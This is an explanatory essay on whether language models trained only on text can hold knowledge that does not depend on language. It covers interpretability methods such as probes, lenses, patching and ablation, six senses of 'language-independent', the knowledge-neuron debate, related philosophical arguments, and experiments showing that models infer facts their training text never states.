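# What language-independent knowledge could mean for a model trained only on text

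## How a network trained on text works, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. It does this entirely by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree widely about whether a network trained only on text can hold knowledge that does not depend on language. The question can mean about six different things. For all of them, much of the evidence comes from experiments that read or change the numbers inside the model, so it helps to know what those numbers are and how much such experiments can show.

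### From a prompt to a prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design from 2017. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as an example. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, requested this outside review of one of its own papers.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Here the tokens roughly match the prompt's six words, though a rarer name would break into several pieces. A table called the embedding then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

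Each of the six positions now has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and the layers of the network update it one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

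h ← h + attention(h), and then h ← h + MLP(h)

The vector at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier parts of the network have added to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The vectors that the network computes as it processes text are called its activations.

In the review's account, attention at "Jordan" adds the information that the previous token was "Michael". The MLPs then use the pair like a database key, adding the facts that training has stored under it, such as basketball and Chicago. The network retrieves a set of facts at "Jordan" because the text has not yet mentioned a sport and no position in such a model can draw on later ones. Attention at the final "of" then fetches the one needed to complete the sentence. Barez and colleagues are more cautious about such explanations, because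 an experiment can show that one component supplies a fact without ruling out other routes to the same answer.

Another fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, and "basketball" should have the highest probability.

Training uses the same procedure on text whose continuation is already known. At each position, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If the next token is "basketball" and the network gave it a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69; at 1%, it is 4.6. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The loss depends only on the output and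 doesn't directly constrain how the intermediate vectors represent anything, so researchers have to find out what those vectors contain by experiment.

### Tokens that are not words

This procedure isn't specific to language. A token can be a chess move, an amino acid in a protein, a symbol in a computer program or a single digit, and the loss is calculated the same way. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers only on strings of nested brackets. The basic vocabulary had 42 tokens, and the smallest network had about 15,000 weights. The networks learned the nested structure well enough to predict a closing bracket correctly at least 98% of the time when it was ten or more positions from its opener.

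Even a model trained only on text learns from more than ordinary language, because large text collections also contain code, tables, game records and scientific sequences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that identify a protein's biological function from its raw sequence. The model may have learned to do this partly from sentences about proteins and partly from the sequences themselves, both of which count as text.

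Tokens also don't match concepts one to one. Many models split numbers into digits, so 22 takes two tokens, but the reviewer of the Anthropic paper expects a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result to represent it as a single direction.

### Reading activations

The oldest of the common tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the layer's vector at each word, labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and trains a simple classifier on some of the labeled vectors. If the classifier labels the remaining words correctly, the vectors contain this information in a form that a simple function can extract.

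But the classifier might score well just by memorising words. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using any grammatical information. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, retraining the probe on these labels, and subtracting its score from the score on the real task. The probe can only succeed on this control task by memorising, so the difference, which they call selectivity, discounts what it could have memorised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that a control task looks little like language, because it gives "love" one fixed label when the real word is sometimes a noun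 and sometimes a verb.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from the middle of the network, applies the unembedding as if this were the last layer, and lists the tokens that score highest. If a sensible word appears at the top, the activation already points towards that word in the coordinates the output stage uses. If none appears, we can conclude very little, because middle layers may represent the same content in other coordinates. *JLence*, an unreviewed personal project, reports a large gap between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a related tool that corrects for the change of coordinates. When the open model Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the logit lens ranked "Paris" somewhere between 50,000th and 120,000th in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens ranked it within the top 61 by layers 8 to 10.

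Lens results can also look better than they are. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test by a self-described beginner, found a correlation of 0.66 between how common a token is and a fixed bonus that the final stage adds to its score. A lens that mostly returns commas can score fairly well on a measure based on these scores.

### Changing activations

Probes and lenses do not change the network's computation, so neither can establish that the network uses the information they detect. To test this, researchers intervene by altering activations during a run and observing the effect on the output.

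Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the open model Gemma-3-4B-it answers a question about Russia, and the researcher replaces the vector at "Russia" with the vector from the same prompt about Japan. The answer changes only if the replacement happens at or before layer 21, because after that the model has already copied the relevant information to later positions. A successful patch shows where and at what stage of processing the model holds a piece of information, but not whether the model computed it there.

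He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, illustrate the difficulty with a network of communicating parts. One part stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the first part might send the holder's name for the second to look up, or a finished answer for the second to repeat. An ordinary patch usually gives the same result either way, so He and Wu choose cases in which each possibility gives a different answer. In the original input, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. After the other input's message is patched into the original, "room" means that the second part did not use the message, "kitchen" means that it repeated a finished answer, and "hospital" means that it combined the name "Bill" with its own record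 of where Bill is. Their 6.9-million-parameter language model gave the answer predicted only by combination in 97% of cases.

Ablation tests part of a network by removing it. To delete a direction d of length one from an activation, the researcher subtracts the part that lies along it: h ← h − (h·d)d. If performance collapses, either the network needed that direction or the deletion did general damage, so careful studies also delete random directions for comparison. If performance holds up, the network may still have been using the direction, with something else taking over after the deletion. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found this problem in Ouro-2.6B, an open model that runs its 48 layers four times, with each pass tending to rebuild what an ablation in an earlier pass removed. He and Wu found that a variant with a spare route between its parts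 performed almost as well after ablation, although patching showed that the main route was in use. Ablation and patching can disagree even about the same components. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) examined five cases, and in all of them the measured effects differed by 0.22 to 0.85, where 1.0 is complete recovery under patching.

Steering adds a direction d to the model's hidden state h, h ← h + αd, where α sets the strength. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, that direction can influence refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that it need not be the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of it. Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore studies a setting in which a working direction is known to exist, the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. If a probe there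 predicts the year but steering with its direction doesn't change the model's answer, the problem is with the probe.

### Present but idle

An invented network makes the gap between presence and use easy to see. Give it the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and let the vector at the last position have two entries. The first, s, is +1 when the subject ("keys") is plural and −1 when it is singular. The second, n, records the same thing about the nearer noun, "cabinet". Let the output stage compute

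score("are") − score("is") = 4s + 0n

Here s = +1 and n = −1, so "are" leads by 4, which gives it about 98% of the probability that the two verbs share. A probe for the number of the nearer noun reads n and is right every time. It will pass any control task, because the information is there. But ablating n by setting it to zero leaves the lead at 4, and so does patching in n = +1 from "The keys to the cabinets". Patching in s = −1 from "The key to the cabinet" flips the verb to "is". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) draws the same contrast between a property that governs the next token and one that only varies with the context.

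Two complications also apply to real models. First, if every sentence in the probe's training set had paired a plural subject with a plural second noun, s and n would have been identical there, and the probe might have put half its weight on s. Steering along that probe would change the verb, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the cabinet was responsible. Second, although n doesn't affect the verb, it may well affect later predictions, such as the choice between "it" and "them" after "The keys to the cabinet are on top of".

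Sharma and colleagues found something close to this in their bracket networks. A probe could read how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the directions it used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. However, when the researchers intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that the decodable directions do help determine where attention goes. It is therefore safer to describe these directions as decodable but not needed, and the finding covers two-layer networks on a task that depends on finding one matching token.

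Results from larger models are more mixed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into its component features. Removing the features that also mattered to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random sets 1%. The probe had therefore picked up some features the model uses, along with many it does not. Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

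### Evidence from models that are not text-only

Much of the strongest recent evidence comes from Claude and other production models, which are not text-only in the strict sense of being trained solely to predict tokens in text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, and Anthropic trained it further to behave as an assistant. Such training changes a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after it, and found that concepts such as empathy or concern for safety appeared while the model was still processing a user's message only after the training. Applying a finding about Claude to a text-only model therefore requires either an argument that it transfers or a repeat of the experiment on a suitable open model.

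Several people have tried to reproduce the Anthropic paper's central claim, that a small set of directions tied to particular tokens holds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The outside reviewer reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has open weights, but a model with open weights is not necessarily text-only. *JLence* used older text models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, at sizes from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reports that five of six headline findings held. Its clearest evidence from a text-only model is from Gemma-2-9B without instruction training, where both "France" and "Paris" appear in the middle layers on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The finding that failed was selectivity, the claim that removing these directions damages reasoning in particular. In the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B, removing them reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, and removing random directions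 reduced it by 31.8%. The project attributes this failure to model size and its simpler method, which is plausible but untested.

Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Ouro and on Huginn, another open model that reuses its layers. They could read and steer content of the expected kind in both models, but Huginn never put an inserted concept into words (0 of 97 attempts). On GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens at nearly every layer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped activations in Llama-3.1-8B between runs where the model adopted a number shown in an arithmetic prompt and runs where it did not. Swapping the part built from token directions left the adoption rate at 45 to 47%, while swapping everything else brought it to zero.

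## What "language-independent" and "knowledge" can each mean

Swapping activations between runs can show what a state inside a model does, but whether that state counts as language-independent knowledge also depends on what "language-independent" and "knowledge" mean. Two short arguments about text-only models start from true premises and reach opposite conclusions, neither of which follows. One is that everything the model knows is verbal, because it takes in and produces only text. The other is that the model contains only vectors, and since a vector isn't a word, nothing it knows is verbal.

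The argument from text owes much of its appeal to Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta. In their August 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argued that language holds only a small part of human knowledge. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, they also argued that much human and animal knowledge is neither verbal nor symbolic, so a language model could not come close to human intelligence however long it was trained. LeCun has kept to this view, telling Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that "we're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." A Chinese news report by IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives his arithmetic. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve, at about 2 megabytes a second. A large model's 20 to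 30 trillion training tokens, at three bytes each, come to about the same amount.

This case is about what text leaves out. It may be right, but the byte count compares amounts of input and doesn't settle what a system can work out from them. The short argument needs a different claim, that whatever a model does get from text must itself be verbal. That doesn't follow from the model's input and output being verbal. Suppose an accountant receives only a shop's daily takings and sends back only forecasts. From those figures she can still discover a fact about the shop's opening hours, that it closes on Mondays.

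LeCun's own hopes for video rest on the same kind of discovery. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, as based on the hope that prediction will lead the system to the underlying structure. A network that predicts video might learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Nobody would object that such a network could only have knowledge of pixels. LeCun can reply that text carries much less of the world's structure than video does, but that claim about text has to be tested.

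The argument from vectors draws a conclusion about content from format alone. A vinyl record of a poetry reading is a groove in plastic, but it still holds words. Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is a physical or computational state, from the content it carries. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes the vehicle in a language model to be a pattern of activations across many inputs. Because every state in the network is a vector, even one that carries only the fact that the previous token was "Michael", being a vector can't distinguish the verbal states from the others.

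### Six senses of "language-independent"

Each argument also relies on its own idea of what "language-independent" means. At least six such ideas are in use, and they are easiest to tell apart starting from a case where none applies.

Suppose a model reads "Paris is the capital of France" and stores an English record with one slot each for the subject, relation and object. The record is in the parts of the model that process English sentences. The model uses it to answer when someone asks for the capital of France in ordinary English, but uses a separate record when the question is in French or is worded unusually in English. Each example below changes only one thing about this case.

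Knowledge is unstated if no sentence in the training text states it. For example, a model might read that Ann is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Cy, and also store a record that Ann is taller than Cy.

Knowledge is language-neutral if one stored state serves all languages and wordings. The model then keeps a single record about Paris, still with its three slots, and answers from it in French, Japanese or English. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) uses "language-independent" in this sense in the phrase "language-independent knowledge neurons".

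Knowledge has a non-sentential format if the state is not structured like a sentence. For example, the model might store the English names of the weekdays as seven points around a circle, so that the step from Sunday to Monday is the same as the step from Monday to Tuesday. In this example, the text states the order of the days, and the French names have a separate circle.

Knowledge is separable if it survives when a researcher ablates the parts of the model that process language. Suppose the model learned 7 × 8 = 56 from a printed table and stores it as a string of symbols in parts that handle only digits. After the ablation, the model can still complete "7 × 8 =", but it can't complete "seven times eight is" because it stored the number-word version separately, in the ablated parts.

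Knowledge is unreported if the model uses it through states that do not affect its statements about the subject. Suppose a model writes "an hour" and "a university" correctly by following a stored rule about vowel sounds. When asked for the rule, it draws on different states and answers that "an" goes before the letters a, e, i, o and u.

Finally, knowledge is inexpressible if no text of feasible length would convey it. For example, a model could learn a directory of ten billion people, with every entry taken from a sentence in its training text, and give any entry on request. But at ten words an entry, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 760 years to read the whole directory.

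Each example has one of the six properties and lacks the other five, so together they show that none of the senses entails any other. The table pairs each example with an inference it rules out.

| Sense | Example with this property alone | Tempting inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Ann is taller than Cy | No sentence states it, so text could not convey it |
| Language-neutral | One record about Paris for every language | It belongs to no particular language, so it is not built like a sentence |
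| Non-sentential format | The circle of weekdays | It is not built like a sentence, so no sentence can convey it |
| Separable | 7 × 8 = 56 in the digit-handling parts | It survives without language processing, so every language draws on it |
| Unreported | The rule behind "an hour" | The model does not report it, so words cannot express it |
| Inexpressible | The directory of ten billion people | Text cannot convey the whole, so the training text never stated it |

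The last row is the weakest, because the entailment roughly holds for a single fact. If a sentence in the training text states the fact, that sentence is a short text that conveys it. The entailment fails only for a body of knowledge that the text states piece by piece. Because the examples are invented, they show only that one property can occur without another. Experiments would have to determine whether some of the properties nearly always occur together in real models, as they may.

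### Information, use and belief

"Knowledge" can also mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, it is information that a probe can read in the model's activations. A stronger sense requires the model to use that information. The grammatical number of "cabinet" fails this requirement in the invented network that chose between "is" and "are", because the network didn't use it. The strongest sense requires something like a belief, a state that functions as the model's view of what is true.

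Harding's three criteria spell out the middle standard. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if a particular activation could in principle misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To support this, the researcher would have to find a state that usually distinguishes nouns from verbs, show that later layers rely on it, and show that it has the wrong value here. If correcting the value makes BERT accept the sentence, the explanation looks good.

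Without the misrepresentation criterion, a model has no way of being wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that an outside reader can call a model's statement false even though, by the model's own standard, it is predicting the next token well. Harding ties error to the task, so that a state misrepresents when it leads later layers to treat an input as having a property the input lacks.

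*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes it less general and so weakens the explanations it can support. If a state represents nounhood for judging grammar, Harding's criteria leave open whether it also represents nounhood for translation. This matters for language independence because to claim that knowledge is language-neutral or separable is to claim that the same state plays the same role under different conditions. On Harding's account, establishing that claim takes several tests.

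*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for when an internal state that marks sentences as true or false counts as a belief. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that what a probe reads from the model's state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This requirement is too easy to meet, because true answers to well-settled questions tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe could be detecting those instead. An earlier study tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained, on sentences without negations, to detect truth with over 80% accuracy. On a set of common facts that included negated sentences, the probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they had received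 some training on other negations.

Coherence requires a state to mark related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should also mark a rewording as true and the negation as false. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants. The evidence on uniformity is mildly unfavourable, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

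The fourth requirement, use, resembles Harding's but is harder to check because nobody fully knows how a model turns its beliefs into text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because a state that marks sentences true or false can mark one wrongly.

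The belief standard's tests start from sentences, which puts knowledge structured like a map or a circle at a disadvantage, however much the model relies on it. Herrmann and Levinstein notice part of this problem and suggest, in a footnote, studying how a model itself represents possibilities. Until someone does, Harding's standard is fairer for states that may not be sentence-like, and "belief" is best kept for states that meet the belief standard.

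### Do neurons store facts or patterns of words?

A dispute about where models store facts shows how much depends on the choice of standard. In 2021, Geva and colleagues were among the first to compare MLPs to a database with keys. Dai and colleagues then claimed that a handful of "knowledge neurons", single units of an MLP, store a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". Meng and colleagues developed ROME, an editing method that changes a model's answers by rewriting MLP weights.

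Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that these weights store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Their first point is that grammar localises in the same way as facts. In BERT, they used Dai's search to find one neuron for the plural "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural modifiers less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron seemed to track which words occur together. Suppressing such neurons also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

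ROME did much better by its own standard, with success rates between 96% and 100%. But when Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada was Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" or "odontalgia". They conclude that the method changes an association between particular tokens and leaves the knowledge, if there is any, unchanged.

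This is a coherence test applied to edits, and the result is strong evidence against the claim that ROME rewrites what a model knows, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model knows anything. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for all three wordings. The failed edit is consistent with the model having learned three separate associations, but also with it having one piece of knowledge about dentists that the edit bypassed for the word "toothache".

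Later work gives other reasons to doubt that a model stores each fact in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the vectors at her name through only selected layers, and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. For most facts, the model needed only a few layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by interfering with a necessary step, which need not be where the model stores the fact.

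*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* describes redundancy on a smaller scale, in pairs of what it calls degenerate knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neuron in a pair has little effect, but suppressing both sharply reduces the probability of the right answer.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further than Niu and colleagues and denies that Dai's neurons store anything specific to a fact. In a replication on 20 prompts, many of the same neurons were identified whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they store the answer. The paper compares the neurons to highway signs, because changing a sign redirects traffic even though the sign never contained the destination. The sample is small, but the same warning applies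 to any method that concludes a component stores a fact because changing it affects the output.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). They searched for neurons that respond steadily to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found the same neuron for Barack Obama under most alternative spellings of his name. Reversing and tripling its activation cut a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. They then replaced names in questions with a meaningless X, gave X the average vector for all entities, and switched on a single entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used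 the wrong entity's neuron.

These results don't revive the original thesis. The effects were weaker in the six other models, the entities were all well known, and only 131 of the 200 neurons passed the test for a selective effect. The Obama neuron also only identifies the person, while the rest of the network supplies facts about him, such as that his wife is Michelle. Still, the neuron responds to many spellings of his name, and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for acronyms and for "Paris" in several languages. A pattern tied to particular tokens would not be this stable, so Niu and colleagues' description can't apply to everything in the MLPs.

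### Could a token predictor have non-verbal knowledge at all?

A more radical objection is that the distinction between verbal and non-verbal knowledge makes no sense for a language model. Knowledge has to make some difference to what its owner does, and a token predictor only assigns probabilities to tokens. Every state inside it therefore matters only through its effect on tokens, leaving nothing for "non-verbal" to describe.

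Donald Davidson's essay "Thought and Talk" (1975) seems to strengthen the objection. Davidson held that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others can have thoughts. One of his reasons is that we need the fine distinctions of speech to attribute precise thoughts. Suppose a dog's master is also the president of a bank. The dog may behave as if it knows that its master is home, but nothing in its behaviour shows whether it also knows that the president of the bank is home. His other reason is that to have a belief one must understand that one could be mistaken, and he thought that this understanding arises only in communication. Unlike the dog, a text-only model produces plenty of text but has no other behaviour, so it would seem to have no way to show non-verbal knowledge.

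Davidson's conclusion, however, is about who can have thoughts. It doesn't imply that all of a speaker's thoughts are verbal, or that she says everything she thinks. Someone who accepts his second reason, and doubts that a language model understands error, should conclude that the model has no beliefs at all, rather than that its knowledge is verbal.

His first reason assumes that an interpreter can observe only behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models provide little behavioural evidence, but researchers can read and alter every internal state. They also reject inferring how a model works from the claim that it only predicts sequences. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced animals that keep track of the truth, at least in some domains some of the time.

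There is also a mathematical reason why effects on tokens can't be the whole story. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a predictor as two stages, h, which turns an input x into an internal representation, and c, which turns the representation into a prediction. The predictions fix a property of h only if every permitted pair of stages with the same predictions agrees on that property. Many properties fail this test if the permitted pairs include simple changes of coordinates. Take the weekdays on their circle, multiply every vector by an invertible matrix A that squashes the circle into a thin ellipse, and have the next stage undo the change first:

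c(A⁻¹(A·h(x))) = c(h(x))

The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, but the days are evenly spaced in one and bunched together in the other. Deleting the same direction from both can therefore produce different mistakes. So a difference in format can be real and testable even though it never affects ordinary outputs.

A network that outputs only chess moves is a clear test of the objection. It is trained on records of moves such as Nf3 and Bb5, and never on sentences. Suppose one of its states tracks the black knight on c6. When a white bishop is on b5, that state makes Bxc6, the capture of the knight, more likely. The state affects only token probabilities, as in a language model, so by the objection's reasoning, knowing where the knight is would be verbal knowledge.

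If a defender accepts this and says that chess notation is a language, then "verbal" just means "able to affect tokens", and tokens can be anything. LeCun describes attempts to cut video into small squares and feed them to a model as if they were words. He thinks this works badly, but even if it worked well, nobody would call the resulting knowledge of falling objects verbal. The same rule would also wrongly make a person's knowledge of chess muscular, because whatever a person knows can affect the outside world only through the body, mostly through muscles.

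Part of the objection is still right. A state that would make no difference to any token on any input doesn't count as knowledge, which is Harding's use criterion again. Outputs alone also can't establish that knowledge has a non-sentential format or that it is separable, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to support those claims.

The chess network is also weaker evidence than it may seem. It has no language parts to disable and produces no statements about chess that its play could contradict, so there is no point in asking whether its knowledge is separable from language or unreported. Those questions only become interesting in a model that has learned both sentences and game records, and such a model might rely on sentences to handle chess. Networks trained on board-game moves show what prediction can produce, but whether a language model contains anything similar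 has to be checked in the language model.

Davidson's problem about the dog also arises here, because the state that tracks the knight might represent "black knight on c6", "piece that Bxc6 would capture", or "piece that guards d4". All three descriptions may be true of the knight in every position a researcher tests. The researcher can distinguish some of them by choosing better positions and interventions, such as moving the bishop or blocking its path. But each finer description needs a difference in behaviour to support it, and a network that only produces moves shows fewer such differences than one that can also answer questions.

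## Knowledge that no sentence in the training text states

A chess record lists moves but does not describe the board. If Black moves a knight to c6 and leaves it there for ten moves, later entries may not mention the knight, but its position can still be worked out from the record as a whole. Ordinary text also contains a lot of information that no sentence in it states. The amount is directly relevant to LeCun's claim that text contains too little of the world's structure.

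### What text states, implies and makes likely

Suppose a text gives the straight-line distances between three towns. Ashby is 3 km from Brill, Brill is 4 km from Corby, and Corby is 5 km from Ashby. The text states only these distances, but it also implies that the lines from Brill to the other two towns meet at a right angle. By the law of cosines, the angle B at Brill satisfies

cos B = (3² + 4² − 5²) / (2 × 3 × 4) = 0

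and the only angle in a triangle with a cosine of zero is 90°. A model that works this out has unstated knowledge. A model that merely answers "a right angle" may not, because countless textbooks state that a 3-4-5 triangle has one. A careful test would use distances such as 5, 6 and 7 km, which put an angle of about 78° between the two shorter sides.

The distances don't determine which compass direction the triangle faces. They also fit its mirror image, so a traveller going from Ashby to Corby through Brill might turn either left or right at Brill.

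Text can also provide statistical evidence for a fact without implying it. Suppose the text gives no distances, but hundreds of news stories mention Ashby together with Brill and only a few mention Ashby with Corby. These stories make it likely that Brill is nearer to Ashby than Corby is, but they don't imply it, since Ashby and Brill might share a football league. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that models built from how often words occur together can recover some properties of geographical maps. Such counts also depend on what writers find worth mentioning, so they can mislead.

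### How much a model can learn from text

Information theory sets a ceiling on all of this. Let W be the facts about the world, T the training text and M the trained model. If the world shapes the text and the text shapes the model, with no other route from the world to the model, they form a chain, W → T → M. The data-processing inequality then says that

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model can't hold more information about the world than the text does.

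If W is the direction of the turn at Brill, and left and right are equally likely, then W has one bit of entropy. The distances in the text T are the same either way, so I(W; T) is zero, and no model trained on them, however large, can guess the turn correctly more than half the time. If someone adds the sentence "The road bends left at Brill", the text contains the full bit and a model can learn it.

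Pimentel and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A model computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the parts of speech than the sentence does. At most, processing makes that information easier for a simple classifier to extract.

The chain has to include everything the model learns from. Human raters who correct a chatbot's answers may give it information about the world that the original text lacked, so their corrections also belong in T.

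The inequality limits only the amount of knowledge, not its kind. A program could convert the three distances into coordinates, with Ashby at (0, 3), Brill at (0, 0) and Corby at (4, 0). These contain no more information about the towns than the sentences did, but they form a map. Whether language models build such maps is a question about format. Computation can also produce knowledge without adding information in this sense. For example, a theorem contains no information beyond its axioms, but mathematicians may need centuries to find it.

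It is also hard to show that this ceiling explains a particular model's failure. A model may lack some structure because the text doesn't carry it or because training failed to extract it, as Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Attributing the failure to the text requires an estimate of what the text carries, which the failure itself doesn't provide.

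### Inferring a fact from scattered documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that models learn more than their training text states, because they wrote the relevant documents themselves. They further trained GPT-3.5, which already knew ordinary geography, on documents about five places with names like "City 50337". The documents gave distances and compass directions between these places and well-known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

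A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second circle, around another known city, usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which of the two is correct. Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't infer the answer from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances to stop the model from matching them to figures it had memorised.

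City 50337 stood for Paris, but none of the training documents said so. When the researchers asked which cities the numbers stood for, the ten models they had trained gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models also chose a typical food for each place from a list whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries, and they gave the right option an average probability of 57%. They did both tasks without writing out any reasoning.

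The models probably inferred the city during training, rather than memorising the documents and working it out only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't trained on them. It essentially failed to work out the city, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. The test is limited, though, because each place had 5,045 training documents, far more than a prompt could hold.

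In another task, each document recorded tosses of a simulated coin, and the model had to learn how often the coin landed heads. No list of tosses proves that the probability is 0.8 rather than 0.7, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' answers weren't very accurate, but those trained on the 0.8 coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin did. That difference alone was enough to identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

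The method also worked for arithmetic. After training on single input-output pairs, GPT-3.5 could write definitions for most of the simple functions behind them, including some it is unlikely to have seen often, such as x + 883. It struggled with more complicated functions. When the documents mixed two functions without naming either, it identified the two functions more often than chance, but still poorly.

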